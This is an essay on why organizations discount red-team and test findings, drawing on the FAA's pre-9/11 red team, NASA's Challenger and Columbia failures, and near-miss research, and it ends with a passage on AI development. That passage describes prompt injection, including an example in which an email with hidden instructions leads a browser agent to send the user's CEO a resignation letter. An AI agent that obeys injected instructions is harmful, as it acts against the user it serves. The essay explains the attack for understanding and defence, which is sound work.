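# Why organizations discount adversarial test results

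## Adversarial tests, and how the FAA's red team was ignored before 9/11

In an adversarial test, people try to defeat a system's protections to learn whether a real attacker could. Armies test their own bases this way, companies test their own computer networks, and aviation regulators test airport checkpoints. The group that plays the attacker is called the red team. In a covert test, the people being tested are not told, so a baggage screener might encounter a dummy bomb on an ordinary working day. Developers of artificial intelligence use red teams to look for ways around a model's safeguards. They also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

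A finding is a specific weakness that a test has shown and someone has recorded. Organizations pay for adversarial tests and then often leave the findings unfixed. This is sometimes defensible, because a test can be badly designed or a weakness too small to be worth fixing. Discounting excludes those cases and means giving a finding less weight in a decision than the evidence warrants.

The red team that tested American airport security in the 1990s is an unusually well-documented case. One of its leaders filed a formal complaint after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and two government offices then checked his allegations.

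### The steps from finding to closure

A finding is closed when someone has fixed the weakness and a retest has confirmed the fix. Eight things have to happen first, and a finding can stall at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Explanation that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Testers write down what they tried and what got through | Attacks on the people who report |
| Report upward | The record reaches someone with authority over the system | Attacks on the people who report |
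| Believe | That person accepts that a real attacker could do the same | Realism objection; attacks on the people who report |
| Judge important | Managers see a danger where they might see a familiar flaw | Normalization of deviance |
| Assign an owner | One office takes responsibility for the repair | Agencies that cannot change |
| Fund | Someone agrees to pay | Fixes that cost money and show no benefit |
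| Fix | Daily practice changes, and stays changed | Agencies that cannot change |
| Retest | Testers try the same attack again | Agencies that cannot change |

The explanations differ in what they imply about the people in charge. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a known departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed. These managers believe the finding but are no longer alarmed by it. Managers who object that a test was unrealistic doubt the finding, at least in part, because they think real attackers or real conditions would differ. Cost can stop managers who are both convinced and worried, because they would have to spend money now to prevent an attack that may never come. Attacks on testers have an earlier effect, because testers who expect punishment write less down and managers who have heard that a tester is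 a crank believe less of the report. Some agencies' leaders accept a warning completely and still cannot turn it into new routines.

A finding must pass through all eight steps to reach closure, so small losses compound. If each step had a 90% chance of going well, independently of the others, only about 43% of findings (0.9^8) would reach closure, even if nobody deliberately suppressed any.

### What the red team tested and how often it got through

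The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, set up its red team in 1990. Two years earlier, a bomb in a checked suitcase had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The team had four to eight members at a time. Bogdan Dzakovic, a federal air marshal since 1987, joined in 1995 and led missions until 2001.

The FAA's local field offices also tested screeners, but under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), the department's internal watchdog, field inspectors had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that the X-ray operator would easily see it, whereas the red team hid it in a cluttered bag.

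The team mainly did four kinds of tests, which the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) listed from its records. It tested checkpoints, including their X-ray machines, metal detectors and hand wands. It put opaque objects in checked bags. It also tested the CTX, a machine that scans luggage for explosives, and bag matching, the rule that an airline must unload the suitcase of a passenger who does not board. Headquarters also ordered special projects on subjects such as access doors and sniffer dogs.

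Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, put the red team's success rate at up to 90%. Salon (2004) reported the same rate for the work of Steve Elson, another member of the team. In 1998, Dzakovic's group got past the computer-controlled doors of one major American airport about 85% of the time. In that year's checkpoint tests, where a field office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team reported that they caught about 10%, and about 3% at one airport. A national study with firearms found that more than two thirds got through. An earlier statement by Dzakovic, in *The Paul Revere Forum*, gives similar checkpoint figures, with the team succeeding at least 85% of the time in most cases and 97% at the worst airport.

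Neither government inquiry gave figures for these domestic tests, but Kenneth Mead, the Inspector General, confirmed that the team had found high failure rates throughout its existence. He had no stake in making the red team look good, and his own staff had similar results. His *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (Mead, 2003) reports that in late 1998 and early 1999 they got into secure areas in 68% of their attempts at eight major American airports, and then boarded aircraft 117 times.

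Official records fully confirm only the Frankfurt figure. In 1996 the team sent simulated explosives through the checked-baggage X-ray there, and Dzakovic counted 31 successes in 31 attempts. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel traced the number to a letter that Rear Admiral Cathal Flynn, then the FAA's head of security, wrote to the German authorities. The team had planned 60 trials. Screeners missed the first 13, and the FAA paused to give the American carriers a chance to improve. A few months later screeners missed another 18, and Flynn ended the project. The Village Voice reports the Frankfurt result as 13 out of 13, which covers only the first batch.

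Thirty-one trials are enough to show that screeners were missing most such bags. If they had been catching half, the chance of 31 straight misses would have been about one in two billion. Even with a true detection rate of 10%, a run like that would happen only about 4% of the time.

The San Francisco figure may be accurate, but it is less well supported because it comes from one newspaper. The Village Voice reported that the red team got through in 446 of 450 attempts there in 1998, or 99%, and that intruders in a 1993 test had succeeded three times out of five. Neither the Special Counsel's letter nor the Inspector General's report contains the 446 figure. It also implies a detection rate of 0.9%, which is lower than the worst checkpoint result in Dzakovic's own testimony, about 3%.

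### Where the findings stalled

Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that managers had ordered the team not to write up some of its findings. His example was an airport so crowded with cruise-ship passengers that security broke down, apparently San Juan, Puerto Rico, which his complaint names. In April 1998 his colleague Carrie Hancasky booked a flight from Miami to Barbados, got off at the San Juan stop and did not reboard. The airline should have noticed and unloaded her suitcase, but it failed the test. Dzakovic's account changed somewhat when investigators from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General asked about it. He told them that he had written a report, but that his manager, Leo Boivin, had told him to leave out a remark by the airline's station manager: "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." Hancasky did not recall the remark, and Boivin denied giving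 any such order. The investigators found a written report for that trip and for every other one. The claim that managers suppressed write-ups therefore rests on Dzakovic's word, and at least on paper, the team's tests were being recorded.

Flynn (2004) wrote in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* that the FAA consolidated its test results and presented them to the airlines and, in closed sessions, to House and Senate committees. In August 1998 Dzakovic wrote to Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, who he says never replied. He and Elson then took their case to the Inspector General's office, to Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office and to members of Congress, but he saw no result.

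FAA headquarters seems to have believed the test reports. It had expected the Frankfurt tests to go badly and, according to the Inspector General, had ordered them to get data that would persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detectors. It had also asked for the large checkpoint tests of 1997 and 1998, to see whether the field offices' reassuring figures were valid.

Judgments of importance are harder to reconstruct. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, reports that many people in aviation security took a decade without a domestic hijacking or bombing as confirmation that screening worked. James May, president of the airlines' trade association, was still making this argument after the attacks, pointing out that some nine billion passengers had passed through the system without incident from 1990 to 2001. But that number would be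 the same whether the screeners were good or hardly anyone was trying to get past them.

The FAA clearly handled follow-up badly. The red team's charter did not make it responsible for follow-up, which fell to the field offices. They received summaries of the team's reports, but when headquarters sent an airline a letter of correction, a formal notice of a violation, it typically didn't send the field office the letter or the airline's answer. Nobody at headquarters tracked whether anyone had fixed the problems.

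The field offices also lacked the means to make airlines fix the failures. They could fine an airline only based on tests that followed standard criteria, which the screening contractors knew in advance. The red team's tests were informative because the team hid the bomb properly, but this went beyond the standard criteria, so the FAA held that the findings were unsuitable for enforcement.

From the early 1970s, the FAA wrote the security rules, and the airlines provided the security and paid for it. As a result, Mead told the Commission, airlines typically gave the screening contract to the lowest bidder. Screeners got the required 15 hours of training and usually the prevailing minimum wage, often less than the starting pay at the airport's fast-food counters. At some airports, turnover reached 400% a year. Congress ordered the FAA in 1996 to certify screening companies. The FAA issued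 a first notice of the rule in early 1997, withdrew it in May 1998, issued it again in January 2000 and was ready to publish the final version in the week of September 10, 2001.

The airlines' warnings that security measures would disrupt service were not always accurate. For years they resisted bag matching on domestic flights, arguing that it would bring the system to a standstill. When the government gave them a choice of interim measures after the attacks, they chose bag matching, and flights kept running.

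The FAA did make some limited fixes. After the Frankfurt tests, an FAA regional manager trained the carriers' screeners on X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and pressed senior German officials for several layers of checking. No one told the red team, whose members continued to believe that nothing had been done. Elsewhere the FAA sent letters and levied some fines, but Mead said at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that to the airlines "the fines were a cost of doing business." When his auditors repeated their tests, they still got through.

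Dzakovic alleged that managers kept the team from retesting airports that had done especially badly. The team did go back to San Juan in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and to London Heathrow in 1999 and 2001. Dzakovic replied that these visits were for different tests, not to check whether anyone had fixed the old weakness. The Inspector General's staff could identify only one trip that was clearly scheduled as a follow-up, based on a handwritten note in a mission folder.

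In August 1999, Boivin told the team to notify FAA staff at an airport before testing its CTX machines. Boivin said this saved money, because testers kept arriving to find the machines out of order or without an operator. Dzakovic said that detection rose to 100% on his next two trips and fell again once he stopped giving notice. Investigators compared results from all the team's CTX missions before and after the order and found slightly higher failure rates afterwards, whereas tip-offs would have lowered them. But some team members ignored the order, so the comparison is imprecise.

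### What the investigation upheld, and what happened to Dzakovic

About a month after the attacks, Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that receives whistleblower complaints from government employees. In February 2002 the office referred it to the Secretary of Transportation, who gave it to Mead. Mead reported in August. Elaine Kaplan, the Special Counsel, put further questions to his staff and sent the result to the President in March 2003.

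The U.S. Office of Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Mead had used the milder phrase "programmatic weaknesses." The office accepted as reasonable his finding that nobody had deliberately covered up or suppressed results. The charges about San Juan, about advance notice and about doctored data in a study of screening software also failed for lack of evidence. But Kaplan faulted the government's reply for naming no one responsible for the mismanagement and giving no account of any discipline.

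Dzakovic rejected the exoneration. He accused Mead's office of leaving out his documents and failing to interview many of his witnesses, and he compared its report to a murder inquiry that confirms the murder but finds no evidence that anyone committed it. His objection to the choice of investigator was reasonable, since he had complained to the same office before the attacks. One potential witness, who according to Dzakovic could show that the advance notices went beyond CTX tests, backed out of even an anonymous telephone interview for fear of retaliation. Still, the strongest evidence in the file is against a cover-up. Dzakovic had said that the team's own binder of statistics would show managers dropping each kind of test once it produced bad results. At Kaplan's request, Mead's staff checked the binder and found that every main kind had continued throughout, despite the high failure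 rates.

Kaplan put less weight than Dzakovic did on whether managers had suppressed a finding or nobody had been responsible for acting on it, because aviation security suffered equally either way. The difference matters a good deal to anyone designing a testing program, because punishing managers deters suppression, but a finding that nobody is responsible for needs a tracking system.

The FAA's red team stopped operating after September 11, and the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over its work. Dzakovic lost his post as team leader and testified that for most of 2002 his main job was punching holes in paper and assembling orientation binders for new employees. The TSA assigned no former red team member to its covert testing. Admiral James Loy, who ran the agency, said this removed any concern about continued mismanagement, but Kaplan objected that the investigation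 had faulted the team's superiors, not the team. Loy described Dzakovic's next assignment, in January 2003, as one that would use his skills, while Dzakovic called it make-work. Dzakovic filed a separate retaliation complaint, which was still pending when Kaplan wrote.

In a later interview, carried in AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, Dzakovic said he was earning about $110,000 a year for "entry-level idiot work." A TSA spokesman called him a valued contributor. Dzakovic also said Hancasky was treated similarly for answering the investigators' questions, though her answers had not supported his account of San Juan.

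### The FAA's answer

Garvey gave the agency's side at the 9/11 Commission's hearing in May 2003. She said the red team's findings had influenced screener training, the bag-matching procedure and the computer program that picked out passengers for extra scrutiny. Asked why the agency had been unable to carry out the team's recommendations, she replied that it had carried out "nearly all of them," but admitted that it had failed to tell the team. Mead agreed that the team had not been told, but he did not accept that this was the whole problem, because whatever the airlines did in response had brought no permanent improvement.

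The two accounts are compatible because Garvey was counting changes to policy, while Mead was counting the guns and fake bombs that got through. An agency can adopt most of a red team's recommendations and still have checkpoints that fail the next test as badly as the last.

Flynn was less apologetic. He told the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004) that nothing had lulled the FAA's security staff into complacency, and pointed to the threats against American airliners in the Pacific they had dealt with in the mid-1990s. In his written statement, he called security in 2000 adequate for the low threat at the time.

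### Whether acting on the findings would have stopped the hijackers

Acting on the red team's findings probably would not have prevented the 9/11 attacks, at least not directly. The red team had shown that guns and bombs got through screening, but the best evidence is that the hijackers brought neither. FAA guidelines allowed knives with blades under four inches. The rules on box cutters were unclear. The airlines' checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, barred them from the cabin but permitted "pocket utility knives," and did not explain how to tell the two apart. The 9/11 Commission's staff had a working hypothesis that a number of the hijackers carried permissible knives. At Washington's Dulles airport, two hijackers set off both metal detectors, and screeners let them through after checking them with a hand wand. If the screeners had found a short pocket knife, the guidelines would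 have required them to return it. All 19 hijackers got through screening, and the staff believed they had chosen a plan that did not depend on a careless screener.

Dzakovic's own testimony supports this. He has said that the attacks could have been avoided completely. He also told the Commission that the hijackers "didn't even need box cutters," and if so, better searches for weapons would not have saved anyone. He favored having trained staff question selected passengers, which in the red team's experience was the strongest deterrent. The red team had not foreseen the plot either. When commissioner Jamie Gorelick asked whether he or anyone in FAA security had gone to the intelligence agencies to imagine what the next threat might be, he said no.

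The findings might have mattered indirectly. The computer program and a check of identity documents together flagged nine of the 19 hijackers that morning. The airlines scanned the flagged passengers' checked bags for explosives or held them until their owners had boarded, but nobody had to search the passengers or their hand luggage. The 9/11 Commission heard testimony that a primary reason for limiting the consequences to checked bags was the belief that checkpoint screening worked. The red team's 1998 results contradicted that belief. If officials had taken those results seriously, they would have had a reason to search flagged passengers at the checkpoint, though the rules at the time would still have let passengers keep a small knife.

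Even poor screening may have shaped the 9/11 plot. Flynn surmised that the hijackers avoided firearms because they thought the risk of detection too great. If each of the four teams had needed to bring one gun aboard, and each gun had a two-thirds chance of getting through, as in the red team's national study, all four would have succeeded only about 20% of the time. At the 90% rate that Dzakovic gives for the team's tests in general, all four would have succeeded about 66% of the time. Because a plan that depends on several simultaneous successes is sensitive to the detection rate, the FAA had a reason to care about that rate whatever weapon the next attacker chose.

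None of this justifies the neglect. In 1999, nobody at the FAA knew that the next hijackers would carry knives, and from what the agency did know, a checkpoint that let most guns through was a serious weakness.

### Discounting, and justified rejection of a weak test

Some of the FAA's test results deserved to be discounted. In late 1998 and early 1999, Dzakovic helped with a study in Reno, Nevada, of software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray screens to keep operators alert. By his description, the study tested how well screeners spotted real test objects, comparing the five with the best scores on the projected images to the five with the worst. One of the worst scorers was exceptionally good at spotting real objects. Dzakovic alleged that an official told him to drop her from the data, which the official denied. Either way, the study was weak evidence, because it had only ten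 subjects and the screening company had collected the software scores well before the tests with real objects began. The FAA sensibly ran a separate evaluation in 2000. Mead's staff were also right not to draw conclusions about advance notice from Dzakovic's two perfect trips.

The FAA attributed the 31 misses at Frankfurt to the poor black-and-white pictures that X-ray machines produced at the time, while Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators. They disagreed about what needed fixing, but on either explanation the red team's bombs got onto the planes. The agency also raised the legal objection that the red team had broken the standard protocol. That was a fair reason not to fine an airline over the result, but it had no bearing on whether a terrorist could do the same thing.

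When an organization disputes a test's method, it helps to ask whether it would have trusted the same method if the result had been a pass. The FAA evidently would have, because its own security managers commissioned the 1997 and 1998 checkpoint tests to find out whether the field offices' results could be believed. They had chosen the red team as the more reliable source, so they had little basis for objecting to its method when its results contradicted the field offices'.

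Flynn's remaining argument was that the threat was low. A low chance that anyone will exploit a weakness can be a good reason to give a finding less weight without disputing it, but his estimate of that chance was weak. The FAA's security office had considered suicide hijackings as early as March 1998, and in a presentation to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001 it dismissed the possibility because "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction." In July 2001 the agency stated in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that terrorist groups were active in the United States and had a historic interest in attacking aviation, including by hijacking. By then it had also spent more than four years on a rule to raise screening standards, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the checkpoints were adequate.

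## Normalization of deviance: how known failures become acceptable

Many people in American aviation security took a decade without a domestic hijacking as evidence that the checkpoints worked. Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that the joint did not work as designed.

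In Vaughan's account, NASA engineers examined the problem repeatedly, and each examination ended in a formal decision that it was safe to fly again. When the shuttle came back, the damage NASA had already accepted became the standard for judging new damage, and NASA lost sight of what the designers had originally intended.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each booster consisted of steel segments that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each of these "field joints" against hot gas, and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Rogers Commission, formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reported that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

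In 1977, before the first flight, Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal parts around the rings bent away from each other when they should have pressed together. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable." He drafted two more memos for his branch chief to sign, in 1978 and 1979, but investigators found no reply to either.

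In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight. The events of early 1984, after flight 41-B, closely follow Vaughan's cycle.

| Step in Vaughan's cycle | What happened in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Warning sign | Engineers took apart the boosters from 41-B and found eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
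| Formal admission of risk | Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem |
| Review | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 95 thousandths missing still sealed |
| Formal acceptance | On March 30, NASA headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
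| Launch | Flight 41-C flew in April and landed safely, with more erosion in a nozzle joint and signs of heat in a field joint |
| New baseline | Erosion within the calculated limit now counted as expected |

The new baseline was in use by February 1985. After a flight with much worse damage, a one-page chart for the headquarters review listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," citing the 41-C review. Redundancy meant the backup ring would hold if the primary failed. NASA had officially stopped relying on that in December 1982, when Marshall reclassified the joint as a single point of failure.

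Two months later, on flight 51-B, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring eroded too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base," but every damaged flight that landed safely enlarged that base.

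On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint. Brian Russell of Thiokol had written the closure request in December. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake. The constraint did not come up as an open item in the review for Challenger's flight.

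NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before Challenger, and the Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight table lists erosion, escaped gas or signs of heat at the field or nozzle O-rings on 14 of those flights. The damage appeared on two of the first eight and 12 of the last 15. NASA and Thiokol caused part of this increase when they raised the pressure of the air they blew into the joints to check the O-rings before launch. The higher pressure left more holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. Both organizations knew this, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide an O-ring that wasn't sealing.

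*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter comparing NASA's two shuttle disasters, explains why a record like this caused so little alarm. Some of the warnings were mixed. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, and engineers would conclude that they had solved the problem. The flights in October and November 1984, for example, came back with no O-ring damage. Other warnings seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, occurring on eight of the last nine flights before Challenger, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving predictably.

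### The temperature data

The January 1985 flight, which badly damaged its O-rings, had launched with them at 53°F, the coldest up to then. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol attributed the cold to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, but its engineers also tested how O-rings behaved at different temperatures. They squeezed the rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened in flight, where the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. The rubber stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

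Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F at launch. Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, and its engineers kept objecting after their managers reversed that advice. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had shown O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Nobody included the undamaged flights, so the comparison could not show whether cold made damage more likely.

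| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Damage in a field joint | Damage in a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with field-joint damage would be about 0.4%. All four came after the increase in air pressure, which could have misled an analyst. But among just the 15 flights after that change, the chance would still be about 1%.

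The pattern is much weaker if damage to the nozzle joints also counts. The probability that the four coldest flights would all have damage by chance then rises to about 11%. But Thiokol had a reason to look at the field joints separately well before the accident. In August 1985, it had told NASA that these joints posed the greatest potential risk because their backup rings might not stay in contact with the metal.

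According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. They had no data from flights below 53°F, so any forecast for 31°F was an extrapolation. But they had the temperatures of all the earlier flights, and comparing all of those flights would have made their case considerably stronger.

### Columbia's foam

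NASA went through much the same cycle with the foam insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank. Foam had damaged the shuttle since its first flight in 1981. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six events, the first in June 1983, of the type that later destroyed the shuttle Columbia. NASA dismissed the one in June 1992 as an "accepted risk," and two later ones went unnoticed. NASA did not label the sixth, in October 2002, an in-flight anomaly. Three months later, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

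The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank, a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle, on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board struggled to understand how NASA could have missed such a trend after Challenger. The problem was already well known in 1986. The board noted that Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, had told the Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, that foam damage was an example of how well the program managed risk.

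The Board adopted Vaughan's explanation and wrote that engineers and managers had "continually normalized" the faults they found. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff as a researcher and writer, so this is not independent support for her theory. The history of the foam strikes does not depend on her interpretation.

### Whether NASA's managers broke the rules

The Rogers Commission called the launch decision "flawed." It found that the decision-makers did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Had they known everything, the Commission concluded, they would very probably have waited. It faulted managers for solving problems internally instead of reporting them upward, and NASA's leaders for speeding up the launch schedule without the resources to meet it.

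Vaughan puts less weight on individual failings. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that NASA's staff felt safe because they had followed every procedure. She traces the schedule pressure to the White House and Congress, which set the budget, and to a culture in which NASA had to keep launching to secure its money each year. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly.

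She also describes "structural secrecy," in which an organization's layers obscure how serious a problem is even though nobody is concealing it. At NASA, reviewers at each level relied on the level below for evidence. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature. Days later, headquarters received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

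Vaughan is right that formal procedures drove most of the decisions, but not everyone followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not reported this one. There is also some evidence of direct pressure from the schedule. In March 1983, a week before a launch, NASA waived its requirement for a working backup on the joint. Interviews with Aldrich and another official indicated that NASA approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, though L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

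Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam. But Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known that the seal lacked a reliable backup. He had an obvious interest in saying so after the Challenger accident, but his account is consistent with how little information reached headquarters.

Columbia is the best evidence for Vaughan's view. After Challenger, the managers responsible were transferred or retired early. NASA improved its records of anomalies and brought astronauts into management. Seventeen years later, different people accepted foam strikes in much the same way. Still, this did not fairly test all of the Rogers Commission's recommendations, because the commission had wanted an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, and the office NASA set up never got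 that authority.

### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can test whether a lucky escape by itself makes people less careful. The shuttle histories can't, because the same managers were also short of time and money. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both differently from the one whose mission had failed. In further studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

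In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, about evacuating before a hurricane, the effect persisted when they varied the stated probability of damage.

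People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave participants with different amounts of real expertise scenarios about evacuating a household, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. A report of a successful covert test could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether it ends with "no passengers were harmed" or with what a real bomb would have done.

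Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that near misses change how dangerous a situation feels without changing people's estimate of its likelihood. That would explain why better statistics don't help much.

These were mostly choices about imaginary situations, and real behavior can differ. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions about evacuating again. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety. The study is correlational, but it suggests the effect is not inevitable.

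### How little a clean record proves

If the chance of a disaster is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the highest value of p still reasonably compatible with a clean record.

For ten clean years the bound is about 26%. Even if the chance of disaster were one in four every year, a decade without one would still happen more than 5% of the time. It would take about 300 clean years to bring the bound down to 1%. The same formula works for flights. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight, and the 87 safe flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters with a chance as high as about 3.4%. These are upper bounds, so the true risk may have been far lower. But NASA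 could conclude little from the safe landings alone, and the damaged O-rings were a reason to expect a risk toward the high end of the range.

For security, the calculation is too generous, because an attack has to be attempted before it can succeed. The yearly chance of a successful attack is a × s, where a is the chance of an attempt and s is the chance that an attempt gets through. A clean record is evidence about a × s, but the quality of the defense depends only on s. If a is 1% and the defense is worthless, so that s is 100%, there is still a 90% chance of ten years without a successful attack. If the defense stops nine attempts in ten, the chance is 99%. A clean decade is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the good defense as with the worthless one. An adversarial test measures s directly, which is why a few dozen attempts by the FAA's red team could reveal more about a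 checkpoint than ten years without a hijacking.

Attackers also choose when to strike, so the years are not independent. Someone who discovers a weakness may save it until it is most useful, and the value of *a* can jump as soon as a hostile group learns of the weakness. Booster joints faced whatever weather came on launch day, and most launch days in Florida were warm, but a saboteur who understood the O-rings would have waited for a cold morning.

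### Telling normalization from reasonable learning

A common objection to Vaughan's theory is that people apply the label only in hindsight. Vaughan herself says that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts. Most never hurt anyone, and if NASA had stopped for all of them, it would never have flown. Investigators pick out the accepted fault that led to the accident, while people forget the harmless ones. Thiokol's work in 1984 also looks a lot like ordinary engineering. It found some erosion, proposed a cause, calculated a limit and tested whether a ring could survive it. If this counts as normalization of deviance only because the shuttle later exploded, no one can use the theory to spot danger in advance.

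One way to apply the concept of normalization of deviance in advance is to ask whether the organization set its acceptance criterion before the data came in. The original criterion for the space shuttle's O-rings was that hot gas should never touch them. The second flight violated it, and NASA kept flying without openly setting a new limit.

The limit that NASA adopted in 1984 was better because it was a definite number that a later flight could exceed. However, Thiokol had worked it out only after erosion appeared, and the margin between the predicted 90 thousandths of an inch and the tested 95 was slim. Flight 51-B exceeded the limit in April 1985. NASA attributed this to a prelaunch check that used too little air pressure to reveal a bad ring, and raised the pressure. That explanation was plausible for the nozzle joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, pointed out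 that if the erosion analysis had failed there, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. NASA kept flying while it looked for a redesign. Anyone applying the test could have objected in the summer of 1985, about half a year before the accident.

A criterion set in advance may be a bad one, and an organization that never revises its standards will waste money on harmless faults. It is reasonable to loosen a standard because of evidence that had a real chance of coming out the other way. Thiokol later ran experiments with hot gas, and Mulloy cited them as showing that an O-ring could lose 125 thousandths of an inch and still seal. This was a legitimate reason to raise the limit for the conditions tested, because the rings might have leaked. Another safe landing was a poor reason to raise it, because even with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight, the shuttle would land safely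 19 times out of 20.

The same approach works for a red team's findings. Suppose an airport decides before a covert test that screeners must catch at least 90% of test weapons. If they catch 92%, the airport's managers can reasonably leave the remaining misses alone for a while and spend the money elsewhere. If they catch 60% and the managers then decide that 60% is normal for a busy airport, the managers are normalizing the failure, even if no one ever attacks.

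## Normalization of deviance in AI development

AI developers keep running systems with known weaknesses, as NASA did with the shuttle's O-rings and foam. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that these developers were normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense.

### Prompt injection

Rehberger was writing partly about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. It matters most for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from tests of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions meant for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends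 the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

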